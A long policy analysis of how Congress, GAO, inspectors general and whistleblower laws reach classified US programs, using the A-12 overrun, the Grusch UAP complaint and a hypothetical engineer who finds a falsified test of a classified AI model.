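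Suppose a committee asked GAO to compare how five agencies test AI systems before using them. Buying and testing software is ordinary management, which GAO reviews across the government. But a system that reads intercepted messages could also count as an "analytical technique", and the agency that runs it would decide which description applied.

The head of each agency decides whether to give GAO information that the agency produced. An auditor who disagrees can have the dispute taken to more senior officials, but only within that agency. If the agency still refuses, it must explain the denial in writing and send a copy to the DNI's office. The directive gives the DNI no role in settling the dispute and provides no outside arbiter. GAO's remaining option is to tell the committee that asked for the audit, which can then pressure the agency.

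Dodaro welcomed most of the directive but wrote to Clapper that the "core" clause worried him, because agencies had previously taken a very broad view of what counts as intelligence. A congressional official told the Federation of American Scientists (*Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*) that GAO was better off with the directive, but that it was "not entirely clear how much better". The official expected the stalled review of FBI counterterrorism to be the first test. In April 2012, GAO published a report on vacancies in the FBI's counterterrorism jobs, so the directive probably helped there.

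### The CIA's rule and the requesting committee

The CIA interpreted the directive narrowly. Its regulation, dated October 12, 2011, drops the word "core" and adds any audit of "intelligence capabilities related to national intelligence activities" to the list of closed subjects. Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who runs the nonprofit law firm National Security Counselors, attached a copy of the regulation to *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (2022).

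The regulation also applies to audits that an intelligence committee has requested. In those cases, CIA staff must remove the closed material from the reply to GAO and send it to the committee instead. The auditors may therefore have to write their report without the material the committee wanted them to analyze.

McClanahan exaggerated in telling Congress that Directive 114 leaves GAO with "basically nothing" to investigate in the intelligence community. Dodaro testified in 2018 that GAO had recently been able to examine some facilities and contract management, and it later reviewed how inspectors general handled whistleblower cases. But these reviews all concerned management, and none required GAO to judge whether an intelligence program worked.

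According to McClanahan (2023), in *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, Dodaro also testified in 2019 that GAO had "more difficulties when the request comes from non-intelligence committees". He thought GAO could do more on management and on whether the agencies' investments produced a good return. In 2020 he reported no change and suggested that Congress work with the intelligence committees to get the agencies to cooperate.

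The pattern seems to be old. In 2001 the intelligence committees rarely asked GAO to look at the CIA, and the refusals Hinton described all involved requests from other committees, including armed services and government reform. But the CIA also gave helpful answers to auditors working for such committees. At least then, the subject of the audit seems to have mattered more than who requested it.

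### The security objection and GAO's answer

The best argument for keeping auditors out is that every additional person who knows a secret might reveal it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said during the 1980 debate that the more important a matter is, "the fewer persons you want to know about it". The intelligence committees are small, while GAO has about 3,000 employees and reports to committees all over Congress. Its auditors might also combine secrets that several agencies had kept apart.

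GAO says it follows the same security rules as the agencies it audits. In *Requests for Intelligence Information*, an undated instruction from around the late 1970s, GAO told its staff to observe the security standards of whichever agency supplied the material. They could not take compartmented intelligence out of the building without the agency's approval, and supervisors had to approve access separately for each audit. Auditors and the agency would try to agree on how a report used intelligence, and disputes would go to the comptroller general and the agency head. Since 2010, the law has also subjected GAO staff to the same penalties for unauthorized disclosure as the agency's own employees.

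The number of people involved could also be small. In 2008 about 1,000 GAO analysts held Top Secret clearances, but only 73 were cleared for intelligence information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* (2009). An audit team would need only a few of them.

These safeguards can't remove all the risk, and the agencies' caution about revealing a foreign source's identity is reasonable. That caution is harder to defend on the routine matters where the CIA has turned auditors away. Defense intelligence agencies face similar threats but have been somewhat more forthcoming. In January 2009 the Pentagon told its components not to categorically deny GAO access to foreign intelligence, two years before Clapper applied a similar rule to every intelligence agency.

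### GAO at the end of 2026

Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended on December 29, 2025. Orice Williams Brown, who had worked at GAO for more than three decades, has been acting head since then. By law, the comptroller general designates the acting head from GAO's staff, so the president could not install one, although he can at many inspector general offices.

MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported in April that Brown had asked Congress for $860 million for fiscal 2027, 5.9 percent more than in 2026. That implies a 2026 budget of about $812 million. GAO has therefore avoided the loss of funding that hit the inspectors general's council. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much GAO spends on intelligence work, or whether it has audited a classified AI program, because a report on such a program would probably be classified too.

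GAO's relations with the administration are poor. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke budget law by withholding money that Congress had appropriated. According to Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, the administration dismisses these findings, arguing that GAO has no authority over the executive because it is part of the legislative branch. That claim goes well beyond the 1988 opinion, which accepted that GAO can evaluate programs created by statute.

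On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to be comptroller general. A commission of ten lawmakers normally recommends candidates to the president. *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the commission's members had 24 hours to propose names this time, while the last search took more than a year. A Senate committee advanced the nomination by December 1.

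Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, then said he would keep blocking Ueland because Trump had bypassed Congress in choosing him (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026). Senate leaders left Ueland out of the group of nominees they hope to confirm by the end of the year (Anderson, *GAO Watchdog*, 2026). They could still hold a separate vote. Otherwise, Trump would have to nominate him again in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

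The appointment matters for secret programs because much of GAO's power belongs to the comptroller general personally. He or she can start an audit that no committee has requested, decide whether to sue an agency, and comment on any change to Directive 114. A comptroller general who agreed with the administration about GAO's authority could leave all these powers unused until 2041.

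## Special access programs and the people allowed to inspect them

In 2010 Senator Feinstein cited the Pentagon's rules for special access programs as a precedent for giving GAO access to secret intelligence work. The Pentagon replaced those rules in September 2024. To inspect one of these programs, an auditor still needs a clearance, a legal right to records, and a place on the program's access list.

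### Creating a program and keeping it closed

Suppose an Air Force office has a new sensor that it thinks ordinary classification cannot protect. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), it asks the Special Access Program Central Office, which runs the system day to day and reports to the deputy secretary of defense, to open a temporary project. The Air Force office then has 45 days to submit a plan that describes the secret in plain language, explains why normal security is not enough, and says when the extra protection should end. A working group reviews the plan. Without a decision within 210 days, the project ends unless it has a waiver.

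The secretary or deputy secretary must approve any program that protects something "new and novel". The central office's director can approve other programs with the working group's agreement, and usually adds a new secret to an existing program. A committee chaired by the deputy secretary reviews every program once a year to decide whether it still needs special protection.

To gain access to a special access program, a person needs a nomination from someone already in the program, a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and approval from the official who controls the access list. They must also agree to random polygraph tests and sign a separate secrecy agreement. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary", but it allows contributing to oversight as a reason to admit someone.

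The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency normally inspects how contractors protect classified work, but the Defense Department can "carve out" a special access contract and have another office inspect it. GAO's *Information Security* (1986) describes poor control of secret documents on one such contract at Lockheed. The Pentagon's permanent security representative at the plant was busy with other work and had little experience in information security. GAO thought twice-yearly visits by the regular inspectors might have prevented the problem, and it called for independent oversight.

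By July 2029, every part of the department that runs special access programs must use inspectors from outside the regular agency. The replacements must meet at least the same standards, but the officials who manage the programs will choose them. The inspectors check locks, computers and document controls, so they could approve the engineer's company without comparing its test logs with its report.

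### What Congress must be told

Under 10 U.S.C. 119, *Special access programs*, the defense secretary must send a report on these programs to the "defense committees" by March 1 each year. Those committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress and the Appropriations subcommittees on defense. For each program in the budget, the report must include a brief description, the main milestones and the cost so far.

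| Kind of program | Who may know that it exists | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Anyone, although the details are secret | The annual report to the defense committees |
| Unacknowledged | Only people with authorized access | The same annual report |
| Waived (an unacknowledged program with tighter limits) | Only people with authorized access | A briefing for the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee |

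Under the U.S. Code, the secretary can waive normal reporting if it would harm national security, but must then give the missing information and the reason for the waiver to the two leaders of each of six committees and subcommittees, at most 12 members of Congress. The department's instruction also allows access by the staff directors and one security manager per committee. If a chair wants a colleague's opinion on a waived program, the secretary or deputy secretary must approve the colleague's access.

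The statute normally bars the department from starting a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days. The instruction mentions this wait only for new "umbrellas", the broad groups into which the department sorts its programs. But the statute does not distinguish between umbrellas and the programs inside them, and the instruction itself counts each of those programs as a special access program.

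Congress and the Pentagon were already arguing about these reports in the 1980s. Supporters of stricter rules distrusted the Pentagon's motives and wanted an informed debate about costs, according to the Congressional Research Service (1989). Opponents feared that more reporting would expose intelligence budgets and help foreign spies. A newer section, 10 U.S.C. 119a, bars the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to classified programs they could already see when the fiscal 2022 defense law passed. It also requires an annual report on programs that the department restricts with lighter controls instead of making them special access programs.

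A complaint can easily reach the wrong committee. The urgent-concern procedure sends complaints to the intelligence committees, but their members can see only the special access programs that the department designates as intelligence-related. Even among those programs, if one is waived, most of the members who receive a complaint about it may not know what the complaint refers to.

The department also controls how people in these programs talk to Congress. Its directive bars contractor employees from giving program material to members or their staff unless the central office's director approves, and that provision makes no exception for complaints. A directive can't override the statutes on urgent concerns, but an engineer who read only the directive would think she needed permission. Government employees don't need approval, but they must notify the central office when they brief Congress,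 which would identify a whistleblower who complied.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires people to report fraud, waste and abuse in these programs only through channels provided by the program's security officials, which rules out ordinary fraud hotlines too. Staff must post the contact details prominently in every facility, and nobody needs a manager's approval to use the channels. The rule makes sense because the person who answers an ordinary hotline is probably not authorized to know about the program, but it makes complainants depend on the program's own security staff for the right contact details.

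### How an auditor gets in

GAO staff can get access for a specific project, but the central office's director must first consult the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees, unless a law already requires GAO to do the work. The committee leaders can't veto or guarantee access. Under the instruction, officials "may" grant it but don't have to.

The 2010 rule that Feinstein praised sounded stronger. Under it, GAO staff "shall be granted" access under certain conditions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs*. One condition was that the central office's director agreed, so the director could already keep auditors out. The new wording may therefore change little in practice, although GAO can no longer argue that it is entitled to access once it meets the conditions.

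The 2024 rules have no separate provision for inspectors general. The Pentagon's inspector general has a broad legal right to the department's records, but the office is subject to the same access rules as the rest of the department. An investigator therefore needs a nomination from someone already in the program, which is difficult to get without knowing that the program exists.

The deputy secretary can approve a list of positions whose holders have access to every special access program. The central office also runs a process that gives contract auditors and joint inspection teams the information they need without a full briefing. Neither provision mentions inspectors general, but their staff could presumably benefit from both.

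In 1988, GAO's *Special Access Programs* found that the Pentagon had no central office that knew about all of these programs and, for security reasons, kept no complete list of them. So nobody could tell at the time how many programs had escaped review.

GAO returned to the subject a year later at the request of Representative Barbara Boxer. *Special Access Programs* (1989), an unclassified summary of a secret GAO report, was more encouraging. GAO found that the Pentagon had increased the number of organizations that reviewed or monitored the programs, but that some of them had trouble getting access in time and that the Air Force and Navy had not fully complied with the department's reporting rules. It recommended that the defense secretary make the services follow the rules, and later closed the recommendation, saying the department had revised its directive. The revision dated from January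 1989, four months before the report, so it did not prove that the services had changed their behavior.

In December 1992, GAO's *Defense Acquisition* reported that oversight of special access programs had increased, and compared their costs, delays and performance with those of other weapons programs. Later public audits of these programs as a group seem to be rare, although GAO or an inspector general may have completed classified ones. The department now has a central office and a single database of the people and facilities in its programs, which should at least make it easier to find out what exists.

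### The A-12

The Navy's A-12, a stealthy attack plane for aircraft carriers, was a special access program from the start. In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won a contract to develop it, with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion and a first flight due in June 1990. The companies were supposed to pay any costs above the ceiling.

The following warnings come from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

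| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst estimated that the contract could exceed its ceiling by up to $200 million | The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, gave his superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff projected an overrun of $500 million | They withdrew the paper after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it |
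| March 1990 | Gaylord Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst, projected an overrun of at least $1 billion | Briefers mentioned an overrun to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, but Betti did not treat it as serious |
| May 1990 | The companies told Elberfeld that they would very likely exceed the ceiling | Rear Admiral John Calvert would not take the problem to the Navy's acquisition chief |

On April 26, 1990, Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was doing well. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the companies formally disclosed that they would miss the first flight date, could not absorb the overrun and could not meet some of the specifications. Cheney refused to bail them out, and the Navy canceled the contract in January 1991.

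Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led the official inquiry and found that the existing controls would have revealed the trouble if people had used them properly. He faulted Elberfeld's judgment and found that two of the admirals above him had failed to supervise the contract or to pass on what they knew. The Pentagon's inspector general accepted Beach's account and found no evidence that anyone in Cheney's department had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate. But she criticized Betti for accepting the companies' general assurances without making them show where Christle was wrong. She testified to Congress on December 10, and Betti left his post within days. Abba (2026), a former Pentagon analyst recalling the affair in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, thinks her findings made his departure inevitable.

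The Pentagon had been receiving the companies' monthly cost reports every quarter, but staff kept them under special access rules, and Christle could not read them until late March 1990. He then found the problem within a day or two, which is the best evidence that secrecy mattered. The companies' own figures were hard to believe. By April the work was 37 percent complete and already $459 million over budget, yet they forecast a final overrun of only $354 million. To meet that forecast, they would have had to finish the rest of the work $105 million under budget.

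Security rules also hindered people who had access. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics and had to leave their notes with the company for a security review. The company lost one set, then concluded that the missing notes had contained no secrets. The inspector general questioned why a contractor should control the notes of the officials overseeing it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, secrecy also kept away officials who worked for Cheney and the Navy secretary, and people often passed on information orally instead of in writing.

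However, most of the warnings did reach people who could have acted. The comptroller's staff knew enough to raise the alarm in 1989, and Cheney attended the two briefings that mentioned Christle's estimate. Calvert said he stayed silent because he was "not going to take a problem to" Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief, "without a solution," a reason a manager in any organization might give. The companies had a financial reason to be optimistic, because forecasting an overrun would have reduced the payments they received as the work progressed.

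According to Christensen and Boneck (2013), in *The A-12 Stealth Bomber*, Elberfeld had three advanced degrees and a career that Beach considered a model for others, so inexperience does not explain his reports. Beach also accepted that Elberfeld had repeatedly told his superiors about "major challenges" in the program. Elberfeld seems to have been candid about the technical difficulties but unwilling to report what they would cost.

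Ordinary career incentives therefore probably did more damage than secrecy, but secrecy made it easier to dismiss the warnings. Betti discounted Christle's estimate because he saw Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, and Christle was new because the access rules had kept him out. If a dozen analysts had been reading the cost reports all along, several might have reached the same conclusion, and Betti would have found it much harder to ignore them.

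Outside auditors got into the program too late to warn anyone. The Pentagon's inspector general began her inquiry in June 1990 at the request of Representative Andy Ireland, after the companies had disclosed the overrun. GAO's report *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, requested by the House Armed Services Committee, came out on December 31, a week before the cancellation.

### The complaint about hidden UFO programs

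Congress knew that the A-12 existed, but David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, alleged that officials had hidden entire programs from lawmakers. He had served on the Pentagon's task force on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the government's term for UFOs. In July 2021 he told the Pentagon's inspector general that officials were withholding information about UAP from Congress. He later said that someone had revealed his role and that he had suffered reprisals. In May 2022 his lawyers filed a complaint with the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG).

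The lawyers said that the ICIG found the allegation of concealment from Congress credible and urgent, and that the complaint had not gone into the specifics of the secret information. A year later Grusch said publicly that the government and its contractors had recovered craft of nonhuman origin and were trying to copy them. The ICIG's finding was much narrower than that claim, although many people took it as support. In September 2023 Thomas Monheim, then the ICIG, told members of the House that his office had not audited or reviewed any alleged UAP programs.

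Grusch testified under oath to a House subcommittee in July 2023 that he had interviewed more than 40 people over four years and that officials had denied him access to the programs those people described. He had not seen the craft himself.

By then Congress had created a channel for such claims. The defense law for fiscal 2023, enacted in December 2022, lets people report a secret UAP program to the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), a Defense Department office, despite any secrecy agreement they have signed, and forbids reprisals. If a report to AARO concerns a restricted program that nobody has clearly disclosed to Congress, the department must tell the defense and intelligence committees and congressional leaders within 72 hours of establishing this. By comparison, an urgent concern can take three weeks to reach Congress, and only the intelligence committees receive it.

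The new channel had weaknesses too. AARO did not open its secure reporting form for current and former government staff until October 2023, ten months after the law passed. Its director reports to two officials. One is the deputy secretary of defense, who also chairs the committee that governs the department's special access programs. Someone who suspected the department's leaders of hiding a program would have had reason to hesitate before reporting it to AARO.

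In March 2024 AARO published a review of the government's involvement with UAP since 1945. Its staff had interviewed about 30 people and said they had full access to the relevant secret programs. AARO found no evidence that the government or any company had ever possessed extraterrestrial technology. Some of the programs that witnesses named were real but had nothing to do with UAP. Kona Blue, another program they named, was a proposal that the Department of Homeland Security had rejected. A supposed piece of an alien craft was an ordinary manufactured alloy.

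AARO's account is much more convincing than Grusch's because AARO checked particular programs and objects, while Grusch relied mainly on what others had told him. But AARO did not have Grusch's testimony. Sean Kirkpatrick, then its director, said that Grusch had turned down several invitations to speak to the office, which Grusch disputed. AARO also belongs to the department it was investigating, and much of its evidence is secret. No search could prove that a hidden program does not exist, but AARO had enough access that secondhand accounts are no longer sufficient evidence for one.

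A sincere witness can still be wrong about a secret program. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that for decades some Air Force officers taking command of highly classified programs had received a fake briefing about a captured antigravity craft, apparently as a hazing ritual. Their superiors told them never to mention it, and many never learned that it was false. An officer who believed the briefing could have passed any test of honesty, and colleagues who had received the same briefing would have corroborated the story. An inspector general who only interviewed them might well have found their complaint credible. Exposing the mistake required permission to look for the program itself.

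## Which channels would cover a classified AI program

There is no complaint channel specifically for secret AI work, so the engineer in the hypothetical case would have to use the channels that cover her company's customer. If the company sold the same faulty system to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Army and a nuclear weapons laboratory, she would face three different sets of rules about whom she could tell.

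### Five settings

The table gives the main channels for a classified program in each setting.

| Setting | Inspector general | Urgent-concern procedure | Main committees | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | The agency's own, the ICIG and, for the four big defense agencies, the Pentagon's | Yes, if the problem is in an intelligence activity | Intelligence committees | Some management records, little on collection or analysis |
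| Defense Department special access program | The Pentagon's | Only for intelligence work | Defense committees, or just their leaders if the program is waived | Only if the department's central office grants access |
| Energy Department laboratory | The Energy Department's, plus the ICIG for intelligence work | Only for intelligence work | Armed Services and Appropriations for nuclear weapons, the intelligence committees for intelligence | Broad right to records, except on intelligence |
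| Commerce Department testing | The Commerce Department's | No | House Science, Senate Commerce | Broad right to the department's records |
| Company under a classified contract | The customer agency's | Only if the customer is an intelligence agency | The customer's | Mostly through the customer |

Intelligence agencies already run commercial models on secret networks. In June 2025 Anthropic announced that agencies doing classified work were using Claude Gov, a version of its models for national security customers.

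That summer the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such work does not have to be in a special access program, but putting it in one would sharply reduce the number of lawmakers who could ask about it. In August 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained about "siloes" between defense and intelligence special access programs. The defense committees have endorsed one-time briefings for Intelligence Committee members on some military space programs. A military AI program that relied on intelligence could need the same arrangement.

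The fiscal 2026 defense law also told the defense secretary to set up a team to write department-wide standards for testing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team might be well placed to spot a false test report, but its members would need to be read in to a special access program before they could examine its reports.

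Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so most of the scientists who would test a model there are not federal employees. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons that it had developed with the department's nuclear weapons agency. A complaint about such a project would go to the Energy Department's inspector general. But the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the department's intelligence office as part of the intelligence community. If that office asked the same laboratory whether a model could help a foreign weapons program, the ICIG would have jurisdiction too.

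The Commerce Department tests commercial models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the department's AI institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine new models before release. The public learned of the center's tests of ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI chose to report them in September 2025. OpenAI said the center had found security flaws, which the company then fixed.

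Much of what the center's staff see is probably a company's trade secret rather than a government secret, so they can tell any committee of Congress about it. Telling a newspaper would be riskier, because a separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority. If the department ran a special access program, the rules for civilian departments (2014 text, on Justia) would require it to notify Congress and estimate the program's cost.

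The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, would put a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department. The new office's staff could presumably use the urgent-concern procedure, but the center's staff still could not.

### Whether building or testing a model is an "intelligence activity"

The urgent-concern procedure depends on the undefined phrase "intelligence activity", which Steven Engel's 2019 opinion limited to the intelligence agencies' own work. Nobody seems to have publicly applied the phrase to an AI model, so the answers below are predictions.

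| What the model is doing | Is it an intelligence activity? |
|---|---|
| Sorting intercepted messages for the NSA | Yes |
| Undergoing tests for that job | Probably |
| Screening job applicants for the CIA | Doubtful |
| Choosing targets for an Army unit | Probably not, unless the problem lies in the intelligence it uses |
| Undergoing Commerce Department tests before public release | No |

The engineer's case is closest to the second of these uses. Her complaint should qualify, although her company could argue that a model still in testing has not done any intelligence work. The statute covers problems in the "funding, administration, or operation" of an intelligence activity, and choosing and testing equipment is an ordinary part of administering one. The agency would also normally pay for the tests from its intelligence budget.

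Coverage is more doubtful for AI that screens job applicants, because the ICIG has already rejected one complaint as an individual employment matter. A complainant could answer that a biased or hacked screening system affects the whole agency, not just one person.

Targeting is the hardest case. Suppose an Army model relies on satellite images labeled by an intelligence agency's software. If the software labels a school as a barracks, the mistake is in an intelligence activity. If the labels are right and the Army's model still picks the school as a target, the problem is probably a military one. Someone who sees only the final error may not know its source, and so may not know which procedure applies.

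Section 702 of S. 4615 would require the DNI to review how intelligence agencies use AI to support lethal targeting. The DNI's report would have to explain how the agencies understand the division of responsibility between themselves and the armed forces, which suggests that the division is not already clear.

The ICIG has the final say on which complaints to that office are urgent, so the working definition depends on the current ICIG's judgment.

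Section 609 of the bill could also narrow the definition, because it would limit "intelligence" in the National Security Act to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Tom Cotton and four other Republican senators wrote that this would keep the agencies out of purely domestic work. But if an agency turned an AI system on Americans with no foreign connection, an inspector general could reason that this was not intelligence, and so not an intelligence activity. That would be perverse, because the agency would escape the procedure by doing something it had no authority to do. A more sensible reading is that misusing an intelligence system is a problem in the system's operation.

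### Employees outside the intelligence agencies

If the work is not intelligence, a federal employee may actually have an easier path to Congress. Most civilian employees outside the intelligence agencies come under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), the main whistleblower protection for the civil service. It treats disclosures differently depending on who receives them:

- The public, including the press, may receive only unclassified information whose release no law specifically forbids.
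- An inspector general, an official whom the agency head has designated, or the Office of Special Counsel (an independent agency that handles federal employees' complaints) may receive classified information too.
- Congress, including any of its committees, may receive classified information if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

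In December 2019, Congress added the rule that covers classified disclosures to its committees. The rule doesn't require a whistleblower to go through a 14-day review, have an agency head forward the disclosure, or wait for security direction. An Army civilian with evidence like the engineer's could take it to the Armed Services Committee that week, if she moved the documents securely and gave them to people cleared to see them.

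However, the conditions are open to dispute. Cabinet secretaries delegate most classification decisions, so an agency might say that its head did not classify the document in question. That reading would make the rule almost useless, and a judge might well reject it. The conditions are also hard to apply to nuclear weapons information, because the Atomic Energy Act makes much of it secret without any decision by an official. An Army model that processes intercepted messages may be impossible to describe without revealing an intelligence method.

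The executive branch could also object on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department considered section 2302 in its 1996 opinion on Richard Nuccio, long before Congress added the new rule. But the opinion's broader claim about the president's control over secrets would also apply to the new rule.

Intelligence employees cannot use section 2302, even if the project they work on is not intelligence. Under section 704 of S. 4615, for example, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would provide a secure facility where outside researchers could test companies' models before release. Protecting a model from foreign thieves looks like counterintelligence, but testing whether it follows instructions may not. An NSA employee who saw someone falsify such a test might therefore have neither an urgent concern to report nor the Army civilian's right to go to a committee. She could still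 tell an inspector general, who could investigate but would have no duty to forward her complaint.

It is also unclear whether military personnel at intelligence agencies count as "employees" who can file an urgent concern. The 1998 act does not explicitly mention them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018). A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 1034, protects them from reprisal but does not settle the question.

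### Contractors' staff

Commercial companies build most advanced AI models, so the people who know a model best are likely to be contractors' staff. Three statutes, in Titles 10, 41 and 50 of the U.S. Code, protect them from retaliation.

| | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | 50 U.S.C. 3234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose contractors | Defense Department and NASA | Federal agencies generally | Six named intelligence agencies, and others the president designates |
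| Mismanagement must be "gross" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protects reports to any member of Congress | Yes | Yes | No, only the intelligence committees and their members |
| Protects reports to GAO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee can sue the company | Yes | Yes | The section gives no right to sue |

The first two statutes offer a much stronger remedy. If the agency head denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury.

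Neither applies to any part of the intelligence community, or to disclosures about an intelligence agency's activity by an intelligence contractor's employee. They also exclude anything the employee discovered while providing services to an intelligence agency. That last exclusion matters for AI because companies sell the same model to many customers. If the engineer finds a flaw while working for the Army, she can tell GAO and sue if her company fires her for it. If she finds the same flaw while working for the NSA, neither protection covers her, even if the Army uses the model too.

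Some contractors' staff may have no job protection under any of the three statutes. The exclusions cover all 18 members of the intelligence community, but section 3234 names only six: the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the DNI's office. It covers others only if the president has determined that their principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. If the president has made no such determination for the Energy Department's intelligence office, a laboratory scientist who tested a model for that office would be unprotected.

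All three statutes also let a company punish an employee if an official with the authority to do so gives it an order that leaves it no choice. A mere request from an official is not enough. An agency that wanted the engineer off the project could give her company such an order, but she would still have a claim against the agency, because Section 3234 forbids agency officials to direct a reprisal.

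The stronger protections do not help contractor employees take secrets to Congress. Section 4712 expressly creates no right to disclose classified information, and section 4701 does not mention such disclosures. A person's options for using classified evidence therefore depend on both their employer and their work.

| Person with classified evidence | Intelligence work | Other secret work |
|---|---|---|
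| Federal employee | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees through the urgent-concern procedure | Inspector general, or a committee directly under section 2302 |
| Contractor's employee | The same procedure as a federal intelligence employee | Inspector general, with no similar procedure for reaching Congress |

An engineer on a secret Army contract would therefore be harder to fire than one on an NSA contract, but she would have no clear way to give Congress the evidence herself.

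### Outside evaluators and staff without clearances

AI companies often hire outside firms to test their models. Whether an evaluator at such a firm can use the urgent-concern procedure depends on who hired the firm. If the NSA did, the firm is a contractor and its staff are eligible. If the engineer's company did, the firm is probably a subcontractor. Section 3234 protects subcontractors' staff from reprisal, but 5 U.S.C. 416, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, lists contractors but not subcontractors among those who may file. A subcontractor's evaluator could be protected for reporting to the ICIG but have no clear right to have the report forwarded to Congress. Staff at a firm that tested only the public version of the model, with no link to the secret contract, would have neither the protection nor the right to have a report forwarded.

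The job protections in these laws also don't extend to firms that lose business. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could hire a different firm next time, and none of the three contractor statutes clearly forbids that.

The statute opens the urgent concern procedure to any employee of "a contractor to the intelligence community", and does not explicitly require the employee to work on the secret contract or hold a clearance. Under a literal reading, a programmer on a company's public product could file an urgent concern if the company also sold models to the CIA. Her complaint to the ICIG would not have to involve classified information.

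Suppose this programmer receives an unexplained request to remove a model's safety limits for a customer identified only by a code. She has learned something important, perhaps without seeing any classified documents. If she has accidentally seen a secret, the law still lets her tell an intelligence agency's inspector general, as long as she follows the security rules. That may be difficult, since she has no secure telephone or computer. Her safest first step would be to call the ICIG's hotline and ask how to report, without describing what she saw.

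That rule names only inspectors general "of an element of the intelligence community". If the customer turned out to be a civilian agency, the same programmer could not count on the rule when talking to that agency's inspector general.

### SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who supervises them or can investigate. The report must concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

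The law does little for classified work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It could help an employee who discovers that a model is dangerous before any agency adapts it for secret use. If the evidence is classified, she could take it to a federal inspector general, who is presumably a "federal authority", but giving it to California's attorney general could be a crime. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but submitting classified evidence through it could also be a crime if the people who read the reports are not cleared for the program.

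A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would reach further. Republican Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reported either of two things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

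Workers could report to their managers, a regulator, law enforcement, or any member or committee of Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive them.

The bill does not mention classified information and protects only a "lawful act", so other laws would still determine whom an employee could tell a secret. But unlike the contractor statutes, it has no exception for intelligence work. If the engineer took her evidence to the intelligence committees by the lawful procedure and her company then fired her, she could sue the company, which section 3234 does not allow. The government might still try to keep secret evidence out of court, and the bill would not stop an agency from revoking her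 clearance.

The bill does not list inspectors general among the recipients, an awkward omission for secret programs. A court might treat an inspector general as a law enforcement agency, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "inspectors general" to the list.

Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's labor committee in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The labor committee had taken no recorded action on the bill by June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. Like S. 4615, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

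### Reports that need no complaint

Congress can also learn about an AI program through reports that an agency must make. The fiscal 2026 intelligence law, part of that year's defense law, has three relevant sections on AI, but all three create duties inside the executive branch.

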